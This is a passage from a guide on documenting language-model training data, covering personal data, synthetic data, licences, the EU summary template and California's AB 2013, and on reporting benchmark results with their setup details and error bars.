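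Tests on real data show both kinds of error. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) reports 1.28 million phone-number detections in the Pile. After checking a sample by hand, the researchers estimated that about 278,000 of them, or 22%, were real. For email addresses, the estimate was 77%. They did not measure how many the detector missed. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of 400,000 documents, measured how much four widely used tools missed. Their recall on documents containing US Social Security numbers ranged from 70% to 97%. Seven of the 11 types of sensitive information that the researchers recorded were not detected by any of the tools.

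The right way to handle personal data can also depend on the type of document. Ettinger and colleagues found that a name next to an employer is normal in a conference paper but sensitive in a bank statement. They used one language model to look for personal data on the first page of each PDF and a smaller one to classify the document. They then removed the types of document not meant for the public, which made up 4.9% of the PDFs remaining at that stage. The Apertus team used simpler pattern matching to replace email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, but skipped mathematics and code, where such patterns produce many false alarms.

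A good entry lists the types of data that the developers searched for, the tool and its version, what they did with the matches, and any sources they skipped. It should also estimate what remains, which requires reading only a random sample. In the example, 10,000 documents drawn before cleaning would take about 28 hours to read and would contain about ten sensitive ones. With so few, the estimated rate would be rough, between 0.05% and 0.18%, but it would be more useful to readers than "all personal data removed". *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), a larger audit, covers only 0.1% of a web-scraped dataset, partly because the researchers relied on manual inspection.

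### Synthetic data

For synthetic data, developers should record the model that generated it, the exact version, the prompts, any source texts and the date. Many dataset creators have not done so. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) audited nearly 4,000 datasets and found that the most common generator of synthetic text datasets was "ChatGPT, version unspecified", which accounted for 15% of them. The version matters because a model's errors and the terms on its output can change between releases.

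The share of synthetic data also depends on the stage of training. In Olmo 3's main stage, which covered 5.93 trillion tokens, no source is labeled synthetic. In the next stage, which covered 100 billion tokens and was designed to improve mathematics, coding and reasoning, about 58% of the data is labeled synthetic, including quiz questions that GPT-4o mini wrote from Reddit threads. The share across both stages is about 1%, so reporting only the combined figure would obscure how much of the second stage was synthetic.

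Developers also collect synthetic text unintentionally. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. They analysed 5.1 million pages and corrected for detector errors, estimating false positives from pages that predate 2022, when nearly every flag must have been wrong. The share ranges from 11.6% of pages on the most central sites to 27.5% on the least connected. Overall, it has recently grown by about eight percentage points a year, so it was probably around 11% at the start of 2025.

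These estimates describe the web before filtering, and a developer's quality filters could raise or lower the share of synthetic text. A claim of "no synthetic data" can now mean only that the developers added none deliberately. Readers can roughly estimate from the crawl dates how much got in anyway.

### Licences and lost provenance

People often build datasets from other datasets, and each copy can lose the record of where the material came from. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) describes the datasets used after pre-training as a dense, largely undocumented network of derivations. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) tries to rebuild part of that network for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers. This required working through web pages and papers by hand, and the paper reports that later datasets reused much material from earlier ones without crediting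 it.

Licence information gets lost in the same way. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023), the first large audit, covered 1,858 text datasets for fine-tuning. More than 70% of their licences were unspecified on GitHub and Hugging Face. Where Hugging Face did show a licence, the auditors assigned a different category of permitted use in 66% of the cases they analysed, and the site's label was often more permissive than the creator had intended. The auditors then searched papers and repositories for licences that the creators had given to the data itself, not the accompanying code, and reduced the unspecified share to 30%.

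The 2024 audit checked the terms of the original sources as well as the dataset licences. Only 21% of the text, measured in tokens, had a non-commercial dataset licence, but 99.8% had a non-commercial restriction on at least one source. Often that source was a model whose owner forbids using its output to build competitors, which is another reason to record which model generated synthetic text.

More recent audits have found that the problem persists as data passes into models and applications. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked datasets labelled with permissive licences such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which allow reuse if the licence text and copyright notice are kept. It found that 96.5% of the datasets did not include the licence text. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed 232,270 chains from a dataset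 through a model to an application, and in 62.3% of them at least one link had no declared licence. The popular model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is labelled Apache 2.0 and appears in 1,656 applications. Of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no licence and three require adaptations to keep the same terms.

These figures describe labels, and a wrong label does not prove that a use is illegal. The 62.3% also overstates how many datasets have the problem, because a few popular ones, such as ImageNet-1K and the Pile, appear in many chains. But wrong labels can have serious consequences. Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT label. A US court later held that training on the books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, and Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion.

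Developers should save each source's licence text on the day they download it, then check the licences of any material that source was built from. The Apertus team did this for its fine-tuning data and excluded collections whose creators had wrongly relicensed other people's work. When the team tested its licence rules on an existing fine-tuning collection, the average score across 13 benchmarks fell from 0.443 to 0.417, so the checks can lower performance as well as take time.

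### The housing team's entry

A poor entry for the model that drafts letters to tenants might read: "We fine-tuned the model on 60,000 high-quality letters in English, some of them synthetic. We removed all personal data. Knowledge cutoff: March 2026. Licence: Apache 2.0." Nobody could check "high-quality" or "all". The cutoff date does not account for the base model's training data, and the licence covers the model, not the letters.

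The better version below uses invented names and figures. The team could take most of it from its own scripts and saved files. The main extra work is reading 500 letters, which would take two people about a day.

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Sources | 40,000 letters from our staff to tenants, exported from our case system on 9 April 2026, and 20,000 synthetic letters. The base model's developer has not published its sources. |
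| Size | Staff letters: 12 million tokens. Synthetic letters: 8 million tokens. We counted both with the base model's tokeniser. |
| Training mixture | Three passes over the staff letters and one over the synthetic letters, 44 million tokens in total. Synthetic text is 33% of the letters, 40% of the stored tokens and 18% of the tokens the model saw. |
| Languages | English, except for 310 staff letters in Polish. |
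| Dates | Staff letters: January 2019 to March 2026. Older letters may state rules that no longer apply. Synthetic letters: April 2026. The base model's developer gives a cutoff of June 2025, which we have not tested. |
| Filtering | We exported 45,000 staff letters, then dropped 3,100 about legal disputes and 1,900 near-copies. |
| Personal data | We replaced names, addresses, phone numbers and account numbers with markers. Two colleagues then read 500 random staff letters and found details we had missed in six. We estimate that between 180 and 1,000 of the 40,000 still contain some. We did not search for mentions of illness or debt. |
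| Synthetic data | Model G, version 2.1, wrote the letters from 25 invented cases. We have kept the prompts. Staff read 400 of the letters. |
| Licences | We hold the copyright in the staff letters, but some quote tenants. Model G's terms, which we saved on 2 April 2026, allow training on its output. |

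## Deciding how much to publish about the training data

The housing team can describe its letters in some detail at little risk. A developer that trained on billions of web pages takes a greater risk, because details that help readers may also help competitors or people with legal claims.

Copyright claims can be the most expensive risk, as Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over its acquisition of books shows. A developer that names its sources makes such claims easier to bring, while rights holders who cannot show that a developer trained on their work may fail. Like Company brought a claim in Hungary over the reuse of its news articles by Google's Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice about both the training and the chatbot's answers. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the Court of Justice that nothing supports the assumption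 that Google trained Gemini on the articles, which makes the questions about training hypothetical. The opinion does not bind the court, but it illustrates how secrecy about training data can help a defendant.

Developers may also withhold details to protect trade secrets, since the choice and proportions of sources partly determine how good a model is. People may want to know whether a company trained on their messages, but publishing the messages as proof would violate their privacy. The housing team therefore describes its letters without releasing any.

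The EU and California both require developers who offer models there to publish a description of the training data, but developers have considerable discretion over how much it reveals.

### What the EU template requires

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content on the fixed form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Open-source developers must complete it too, even if they are exempt from other documentation duties. The summary covers every stage from pre-training to fine-tuning. The mandatory fields don't cover material that a model only looks up while answering, so a provider would not have to disclose the one use of Like Company's articles that Szpunar presumed had happened.

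| Part of the template | What developers must publish | What they can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Overall size | One of three ranges for each type of data, such as text or images | The exact size and the training mixture |
| Public datasets | Names and links for large datasets, and a general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
| Licensed data | Whether they signed commercial licences, and for which types of data | Who granted the licences and on what terms |
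| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Names that are not publicly known |
| Scraped data | Crawler names and behaviour, collection dates, kinds of site, and the largest domains | Smaller domains and individual works |
| User data | Whether they trained on it, which services it came from, and the types of data | How much they used |
| Synthetic data | Whether they created any, and which models generated it | How much they used, and the prompts |

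The size ranges are very broad. For text, they are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Olmo 3's main training stage has more than 9 trillion tokens of stored data, which puts it in the same range as a collection of 2 billion. For images, the boundaries are 1 million and 1 billion, and for audio and video they are 10,000 and 1 million hours. Signatories of the Code of Practice already have to record a much more precise figure for the AI Office, so publishing only a range protects them from embarrassment or exposure but saves them very little work.

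A public dataset counts as "large" if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used. With 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion. Developers measure the size after filtering and don't count repeated use. Olmo 3's developers used its code about three times over, but the code was only 1.5% of the stored tokens. Even if all of it had come from one public dataset, the rule would not have required them to name that dataset.

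For licensed data, the Commission reasons that rights holders already know about the agreements because they are parties to them. That is true of a publisher that signed a licence, but a freelance journalist whose articles were included may not know about it, and would learn from the summary only that the developer had licensed some text.

The rule for other private datasets is slightly circular. Developers must name a dataset only if it is publicly known, so they can leave it unnamed if neither they nor the supplier has disclosed it. They must still describe its contents in general terms, including whether it contains personal data or copyrighted material.

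The fields for user data and synthetic data are mostly yes-or-no questions, so a developer with a few thousand synthetic examples gives the same answer as one that used synthetic data for most of a training stage. If the model that generated the data is on the market, the developer must name it and link to its summary where there is one. If that model is unreleased, such as one of the developer's own, the developer must describe its training data in general terms, if known and relevant to anyone's rights. Without that requirement, a developer could train a private model on sensitive sources, train a public one on its output, and disclose only "synthetic data".

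The remaining fields cover the date the developer last acquired data, the languages, any other sources such as digitised books or human feedback, the opt-outs it respected, and the measures it took to remove illegal content. Each part also has an optional comments box, where a developer could add the training mixture or a cutoff date for each source.

### Which domains go on the list

The most contested field is the list of scraped domains. Developers must list the top 10% of the domains they scraped and used, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Small and medium-sized firms must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

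A large developer that scraped 2 million domains would list 200,000. A small firm with the same data would list 1,000, because 5% would be 100,000 domains, which is over the limit. The limit only shortens the list for small firms that scraped more than 20,000 domains, so one that scraped 8,000 would list the full 5%, or 400.

Large sites hold far more text than small ones, so the top tenth probably accounts for most of what the developer took. But the list in the example would omit 1.8 million domains, likely including sites such as an illustrator's portfolio or a village newspaper. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular domain.

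The rule also applies only to pages that the developer scraped or paid someone to scrape. Common Crawl's snapshots count as a public dataset, so a developer that took all its web text from them would name the source and list no domains. Readers need not be worse off if they know which snapshots the developer used, because anyone can look up which sites a snapshot contains.

It was unclear from the start how to measure "size". Two weeks after the template appeared, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that developers did not know whether to rank domains separately for each type of content or all together, or how to account for the size of the content. The answer could change most of the list. Suppose a developer scraped 10 megabytes from each of 900,000 text sites and 1 gigabyte from each of 100,000 image sites. The list would have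 100,000 entries either way. If all the sites were ranked together by file size, every entry would be an image site, and no newspaper would appear. If each type were ranked separately, the list would have 90,000 text sites and 10,000 image sites.

The template requires a list that is "representative" across types of content, which favours ranking each type separately, but it gives no method. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the 10% rule without specifying how to measure size. Until the Commission clarifies this, a developer should state the unit and the ranking method next to the list. Bertuzzi noted that the vague wording could encourage companies to disclose less.

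### Deadlines, fines and enforcement

The duty to publish began on 2 August 2025. A developer must publish the summary by the time it places a model on the EU market, on its own website and wherever it distributes the model. If further training on new data changes the summary, the developer must update it every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Developers of models that were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027, and may leave gaps where the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, provided they explain why. A developer who modifies someone else's model may have to cover only the data used for the modification.

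Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duty took effect. Since then the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so €15 million is the maximum for companies with turnover below €500 million. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly and request corrections, but it will not check whether the developer used a particular work.

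The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, had found the Office very cooperative until then. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies were asked about copyright compliance, including developers that had not published a summary or had ignored informal questions. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to answer. Fines for breaking the rules themselves are the last resort.

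The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream providers, so a rights holder who finds an empty field can report it. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for fines, up to a maximum of ten years.

### California's AB 2013 and xAI's lawsuit

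California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers who make generative AI systems available to Californians, free or paid, and covers systems released since the start of 2022. They must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve things:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose
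3. the number of data points, which can be a range or an estimate
4. the types of data points
5. whether the data includes material protected by copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the data
7. whether it includes personal information
8. whether it includes aggregate consumer information
9. any cleaning or processing, and its purpose
10. the period in which the data was collected
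11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

Some of these go further than the EU template, which has no direct question about whether the data includes copyrighted material. But the Californian law has no threshold for naming a dataset, has no domain rule and does not define "high-level". Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the law has no enforcement clause of its own. The state's attorney general would probably have to enforce it through a general law against unfair competition, and as of January 2026 had issued no guidance on how much detail is enough.

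xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued to block the law. It argues that information about its datasets is a trade secret, and that forcing it to publish a trade secret takes its property without compensation, in violation of the Fifth Amendment. It also argues that the law compels speech, in violation of the First Amendment. US courts usually allow governments to require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures from businesses, and xAI wants them to apply that rule more narrowly. A win on this point could threaten many other disclosure laws, including SB 53.

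xAI's trade-secret claim depends on how much AB 2013 requires. OpenAI and Anthropic have published short, general descriptions. Sokhansanj argues that if the attorney general accepts these, xAI will have to show why its description would need to reveal something more valuable. The law's vague wording therefore makes it easier to defend in court, though less useful to an illustrator. xAI's strongest point may be that the law covers models released before anyone could have known about the duty.

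A federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* (Law360) reports that California defended that decision on appeal by arguing that transparency serves "an important governmental interest". *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision by 28 November. xAI has published EU summaries for at least two models. That may make it harder to argue that the same general information is secret, although California also requires some items that the EU does not.

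### How researchers graded the summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a way to grade the EU summaries. It divides the template into 242 metrics, each for a single piece of information, so a provider's name and contact details count separately. An evaluator gives each metric 0, 0.5 or 1, and more important items carry more weight. The transparency score combines measures of clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and the usefulness score reflects how easily people can find, understand and act on the information.

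In January 2026 the researchers searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They found four from smaller developers, and a fifth document that Microsoft had published with its Phi-4 model. Apertus scored highest, with 92.9% for transparency (an A) and 97.1% for usefulness (an A+). Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33.3% (a D) and 24.5% (an F).

The fields on public datasets show the difference most clearly. The template requires developers to state yes or no to whether they used any, then list the types of data and the names and links of the large datasets. The Apertus team filled in every field of its form, marked those that did not apply, and scored 100% on this part for both transparency and usefulness. In the Phi-4 document, the response to a question about whether Microsoft had trained on public data was "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and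 regulations pertaining to personal information". This does not answer the question, because it would be equally true of a model trained on no public data. Phi-4 scored 3.7% for transparency and 0% for usefulness on this part, and its document was missing the section on user data.

The comparison is a little unfair to Microsoft. The document was titled "Data Summary", but Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether the company meant it as the legally required summary. Phi-4 was also on the market before August 2025, so its summary is not due until August 2027. Still, the evasive answer is a useful example for anyone judging a summary, because an answer that would fit any model from any company contains no information about this one.

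The mistakes in the better summaries were easier to fix. SpeakLeash, which develops the Polish model Bielik, lost points for referring readers to research papers instead of listing its public datasets in the form. Hugging Face lost points for leaving out the field for synthetic-data generators on the market and naming them in the next field.

The overall scores need some care because averaging the section scores, the final step Blankvoort and colleagues describe, does not reproduce them. Averaging gives Hugging Face's SmolLM3 70% for usefulness instead of the published 86%, and Bielik 83% instead of 71%, which reverses their order. Perhaps the researchers weighted the sections without reporting it. Apertus comes first and Phi-4 last either way, so large differences are more trustworthy than small ones. The scoring method is also weaker than having two people score independently, because one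 evaluator scored each summary and the other then checked the scores with them.

A low grade does not mean that a summary breaks the law. The researchers excluded fields that do not apply, but they counted optional fields as mandatory to reward developers who disclose more. A developer who provides only the legal minimum therefore loses points. A good grade can still leave readers knowing little about the data, because the grades measure how well a developer completed the form. Bria AI scored 100% for transparency in six of the eight sections, but it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires very little. The grades also do not show whether outsiders can verify the answers.

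### From five summaries to 80

Two of the researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which has continued the search. The lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). A later count on its *GPAI Training Transparency* page gives 80, of which the lab has graded 64. The page also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which the lab found none.

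| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models with no summary found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C | 0 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ | 0 |

The timing suggests that enforcement made a difference. None of the six leading developers in the January search had a summary, and all of them do now. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, and the later tally adds ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. But the increase from 39 to 80 partly reflects new releases and better searching, and 12 of the 16 ungraded summaries are Microsoft's, many for old models.

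Only 15 of the 64 graded summaries received a B or better for transparency. They come mainly from small or European developers, and NVIDIA is the only very large company among them. More surprisingly, the 46 models for which the lab found no summary include four from IBM and two from Writer. Neither company had any summary that the lab could find, though both were among the three highest scorers in the transparency index. A developer can evidently be open about its data in its own format and still fail to publish the required summary. Some of the 46 may have a summary that the lab missed, or share one with a related model. OpenAI, for example, has a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but apparently none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab could not tell whether Luna's summary was meant to cover both.

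### What the critics want, and what developers could concede

The Commission defends the template as a compromise. According to the Explanatory Notice, the template requires specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights, and protects commercially sensitive information about sources and how developers select their data. The law calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed". The shorter domain list for small firms is meant to keep the burden proportionate.

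Critics object to both the template and how developers use it. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* welcomes the template's scope, which resembles a proposal Open Future had helped develop, but argues that the Commission reduced the detail required by accepting broad ranges instead of exact sizes and composition. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* complains that major providers were not meeting even this reduced standard. In March 2026, when the leading developers had still published nothing, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, a Tech Policy Press article, argued that well-funded laboratories should be able to manage the work.

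The burden of completing the form is a poor excuse for the largest companies, because the Swiss team behind Apertus and a volunteer project in Poland both completed it months before OpenAI or Google did. Blankvoort and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google told Euractiv in January that they were still working out what the rules required. It is plausible that they were unsure about the domain list, given the dispute over size, but not that they were unsure about how to name a crawler.

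The trade-secret argument is stronger for some fields than for others. A competitor could learn a lot from an exact training mixture, but the template does not require one. It would learn much less from the details that the AI Accountability Lab found missing in August. Most developers named Common Crawl but not the snapshots they used. Mistral and some others did not name their crawlers. Site owners need a crawler's name to block it, and they can often find the name in their own server logs. A year after the duty took effect, no developer had listed the domains it crawled.

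Vague wording is even harder to justify. The lab quotes Anthropic's statement that "some data was collected up to" a certain date and Microsoft's that it "may use" a filtering method. The vagueness protects little from competitors, but it leaves readers unable to tell how recent most of the data is or whether Microsoft used the filter. A definite statement, such as "We used this filter on the web text", would be just as short.

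A developer worried about exposure could sort the details by who needs them. Publishing crawler names, snapshot dates and the versions of models that generated synthetic data does the developer little harm, and people can act on these details. The developer could give the exact mixture to the AI Office in confidence. For the 1.8 million domains that fall outside the list in the earlier example, it could offer a search page where site owners enter an address to check whether their site is in the training data, without publishing the full list. Such a page might lead to lawsuits, and developers with doubtful sources will probably not build one voluntarily.

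In a paper on three disclosure fallacies, Orr argues that even a full list of a dataset's contents would not explain why developers chose the data. Two developers could name the same Common Crawl snapshots and keep different pages. Nobody could infer from a list of domains what Olmo 3's quality filter selects for. The EU template requires developers who use part of a large public dataset to describe only their "general approach" to selecting it. AB 2013 comes closer to addressing Orr's concern by requiring developers to explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose, but a high-level explanation could contain almost no information.

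The housing team's entry has the same gap, since it records that the team dropped 3,100 letters about legal disputes but not why. If the team was protecting tenants' privacy, another housing association could safely add similar letters. If the team did not trust a model to draft letters that might end up in court, the other association should keep such cases away from the model. The team could add the reason in one sentence without disclosing any of the letters.

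## Reporting evaluation results so that others can compare them

A buyer who knows what data went into the housing team's model also needs to know how well it drafts letters. Developers usually report model performance as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score depends on the evaluation setup as well as the model, so two developers can honestly run the same benchmark and publish scores that aren't comparable.

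### What to put beside a score

Much of this list follows the advice in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department.

| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact identifier, and whether the evaluator ran downloaded weights or used an online service |
| Benchmark version | The release number and any subset, such as "MATH-500" instead of "MATH" |
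| Prompt | The full text, including any worked examples |
| Attempts | How many the model had at each question, and how they became one score |
| Tools | What the model could use, the software that ran it, and the time and memory allowed |
| Reasoning budget | The effort setting, the limit on output tokens, and the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens |
| Scoring | The metric and the version of the scoring code, or the judge model and its prompt, or the instructions to human graders |
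| Evaluator and date | Who ran the test, when, and any ties to the developer |

The number of attempts allowed per task can affect a score more than the choice of model. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each task on each independent attempt. It scores about 50% with one attempt per task, but about 97% (1 − 0.5⁵) with five attempts if any success counts.

Even a familiar metric can be ambiguous. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 under one evaluation program and 8.79 under another on the same Wikipedia text. The total loss is identical, but the first program divides it by the number of tokens and the second by the number of words. The paper also cites an earlier case in which LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, because evaluators used different software.

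### One model, several scores

Terminal-Bench tests whether a model can complete tasks on a computer by typing commands. The model needs a harness, software that passes its commands to the computer, returns the results and controls when the run ends. Moonshot reported a score of 88.3 for its Kimi K3 model on version 2.1, using its own harness at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests other developers' models, got 85.0 with a different harness, according to msukhareva, who writes the newsletter *AI Realist*.

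The choice of harness can change which model comes first. These scores come from a Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard published by Snorkel AI, a data company:

| Model | In its developer's own harness | In Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.8% | 73.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.9% | 66.1% |

Claude leads by 3.1 points when each model runs in its developer's harness, but Gemini leads by 7.8 points when both run in Terminus 2. A developer could truthfully report either result.

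Time and memory also affect the result. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench, found that moving an OpenAI model from one harness to another lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points. Allowing more time for each task closed the gap, so the drop was mostly due to tasks running out of time in the second harness. Anthropic varied only the computing resources, keeping the model, harness and tasks the same, and saw scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differ by six points.

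The audit also found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Fixing them barely changed the ranking but raised scores by up to 12 points, so someone comparing an old score with a new one could mistake the effect of the repairs for an improvement in the models. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has since changed the resource limits again and dropped tasks that had become too easy.

Models do not all need the same setup. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, advises evaluators to score all models in the same way but to choose prompts and settings to suit the test's purpose. An evaluator measuring the most each model can do may tailor the prompt to each one, while a buyer who will use one fixed prompt needs results for that prompt. The developer should state which design they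 chose, as Moonshot did. A footnote explains that Kimi K3 ran in Moonshot's own harness, while the rivals' columns show their best scores across harnesses. That may even favour the rivals, since the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

### Strict and loose scoring on IFEval

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas or putting the whole reply in double quotation marks. Under strict scoring, the program checks the reply as written. Under loose scoring, it also checks copies with the first line, the last line, the asterisks used for bold text, or a combination of these removed, and the reply passes if any version does.

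Suppose a model opens with "Sure, here is your letter:" and then writes a letter correctly enclosed in quotation marks. The response fails the strict test, because it starts outside the quotation marks, but passes the loose one. The loose score, which can never be lower than the strict score, is arguably fairer to a chatbot whose users will ignore the opening line, but the strict score matters more when another program has to read the output.

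Another choice to report is whether the score counts instructions or whole prompts, since some prompts contain several instructions. If a model gets 100 prompts with two instructions each and follows both in 70, one in 20 and neither in 10, it has followed 80% of the instructions but satisfied only 70% of the prompts. One set of replies can therefore produce four different IFEval scores. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) compiles published results for several models and lists the metric as "Pass@1" for one model and "Strict prompt accuracy" for another. Only the second label identifies the score, because "Pass@1" gives just the number of attempts.

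### Error bars

Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly, or 80%. If those questions are a random sample of many similar ones, a different 500 would have given a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a proportion *p* correct on *n* questions, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives 80% ± 3.5 points. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions.

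The formula works badly on small tests and for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model makes no errors on 200 questions, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the model could never make one. The Wilson interval, which most statistical software can calculate, would put the error rate between 0% and 1.9%. For a score of 83 out of 100, ISED gives an interval of 74% to 89%, which extends further below the score than above it, as a Wilson interval would.

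If a second model scores 82% on a test of the same size, its standard error is 1.7 points. When the two models answer separate samples of questions, the standard error of the difference is √(1.8² + 1.7²), or about 2.5 points. The second model's lead is then 2 points, with an interval from −2.9 to 6.9. Because the interval includes zero, the second model is not clearly better.

Checking whether two models' intervals overlap, as readers often do, is too cautious a test of whether their scores differ. The intervals for scores of 80% and 86% on 500 questions overlap slightly, yet the interval for the difference runs from 1.4 to 10.6 points and excludes zero.

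### Comparing models question by question

When both models answer the same 500 questions, many of the questions are usually easy for both or hard for both. A paired comparison removes that shared variation by counting only the questions where the results differ. If only the rival is right on *b* questions and only the first model is right on *c*, the rival's lead is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and its standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*.

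| Questions only the rival got right | Questions only the first model got right | Rival's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 2 points | −0.8 to 4.8 |
| 14 | 4 | 2 points | 0.3 to 3.7 |

Both rows fit the same headline scores of 80% and 82%, but only the second is good evidence that the rival is better. Readers cannot tell which row applies unless the developer publishes the result for every question. A file of 500 lines, one per question, would be enough, and it could leave out the questions themselves if they have to stay secret.

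Pairing results by task does not make up for a very small test. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared three harnesses on the same 50 tasks and found differences of up to eight points for a given model. Eight points is a net difference of four tasks, and the intervals for all but the largest difference included zero.

Related questions make the interval wider. Suppose the 500 questions come in 100 groups of five, each about one passage. A model that misreads a passage may get all five wrong, so the test contains less information than 500 independent questions would. If results within a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the score is multiplied by 1 + (5 − 1)ρ. With ρ at 0.5, the variance triples, and the interval around 80% grows from ±3.5 to ±6.1 points. The test is then about as precise as one with 167 independent questions. For a paired comparison, the evaluator should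 add up the differences within each group and treat each total as one observation.

Repeated runs raise a further question, about what the interval is supposed to cover. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose a model always solves 300 of the 500 questions and has an even chance on each of the other 200. Its expected score is 80%, with these 95% intervals:

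| What the interval covers | One run | Average of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 500 questions | ±2.8 points | ±1.2 points |
| Accuracy on similar questions | ±3.5 points | ±2.5 points |

Repeating runs averages out the model's own randomness, but not the luck of which questions are in the benchmark. A developer who reports only "±1.2" from repeated runs should say that the margin applies only to the benchmark's own questions. The Snorkel leaderboard gives Gemini 3 Pro's better score as 73.9% ± 2.5. If the test still has 89 tasks, the margin for the model's score on similar tasks would be about ±9 points after one run, and repeated runs would remove only part of that. The ±2.5 is therefore probably either an interval for these 89 tasks alone or a single standard error.

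Scores can vary a lot between runs for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. They warn that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise.

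Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives another reason to repeat each task. Two agents can both score 70%, but one that always fails the same 30% of tasks is easier to work around than one that fails a different 30% every time. The researchers ran each task five times and want evaluators to report how much the results vary on each task as well as the average.

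### The competing reporting standards

Between August 2025 and July 2026, several groups published standards or guidance for reporting evaluations. They differ mainly in what they document.

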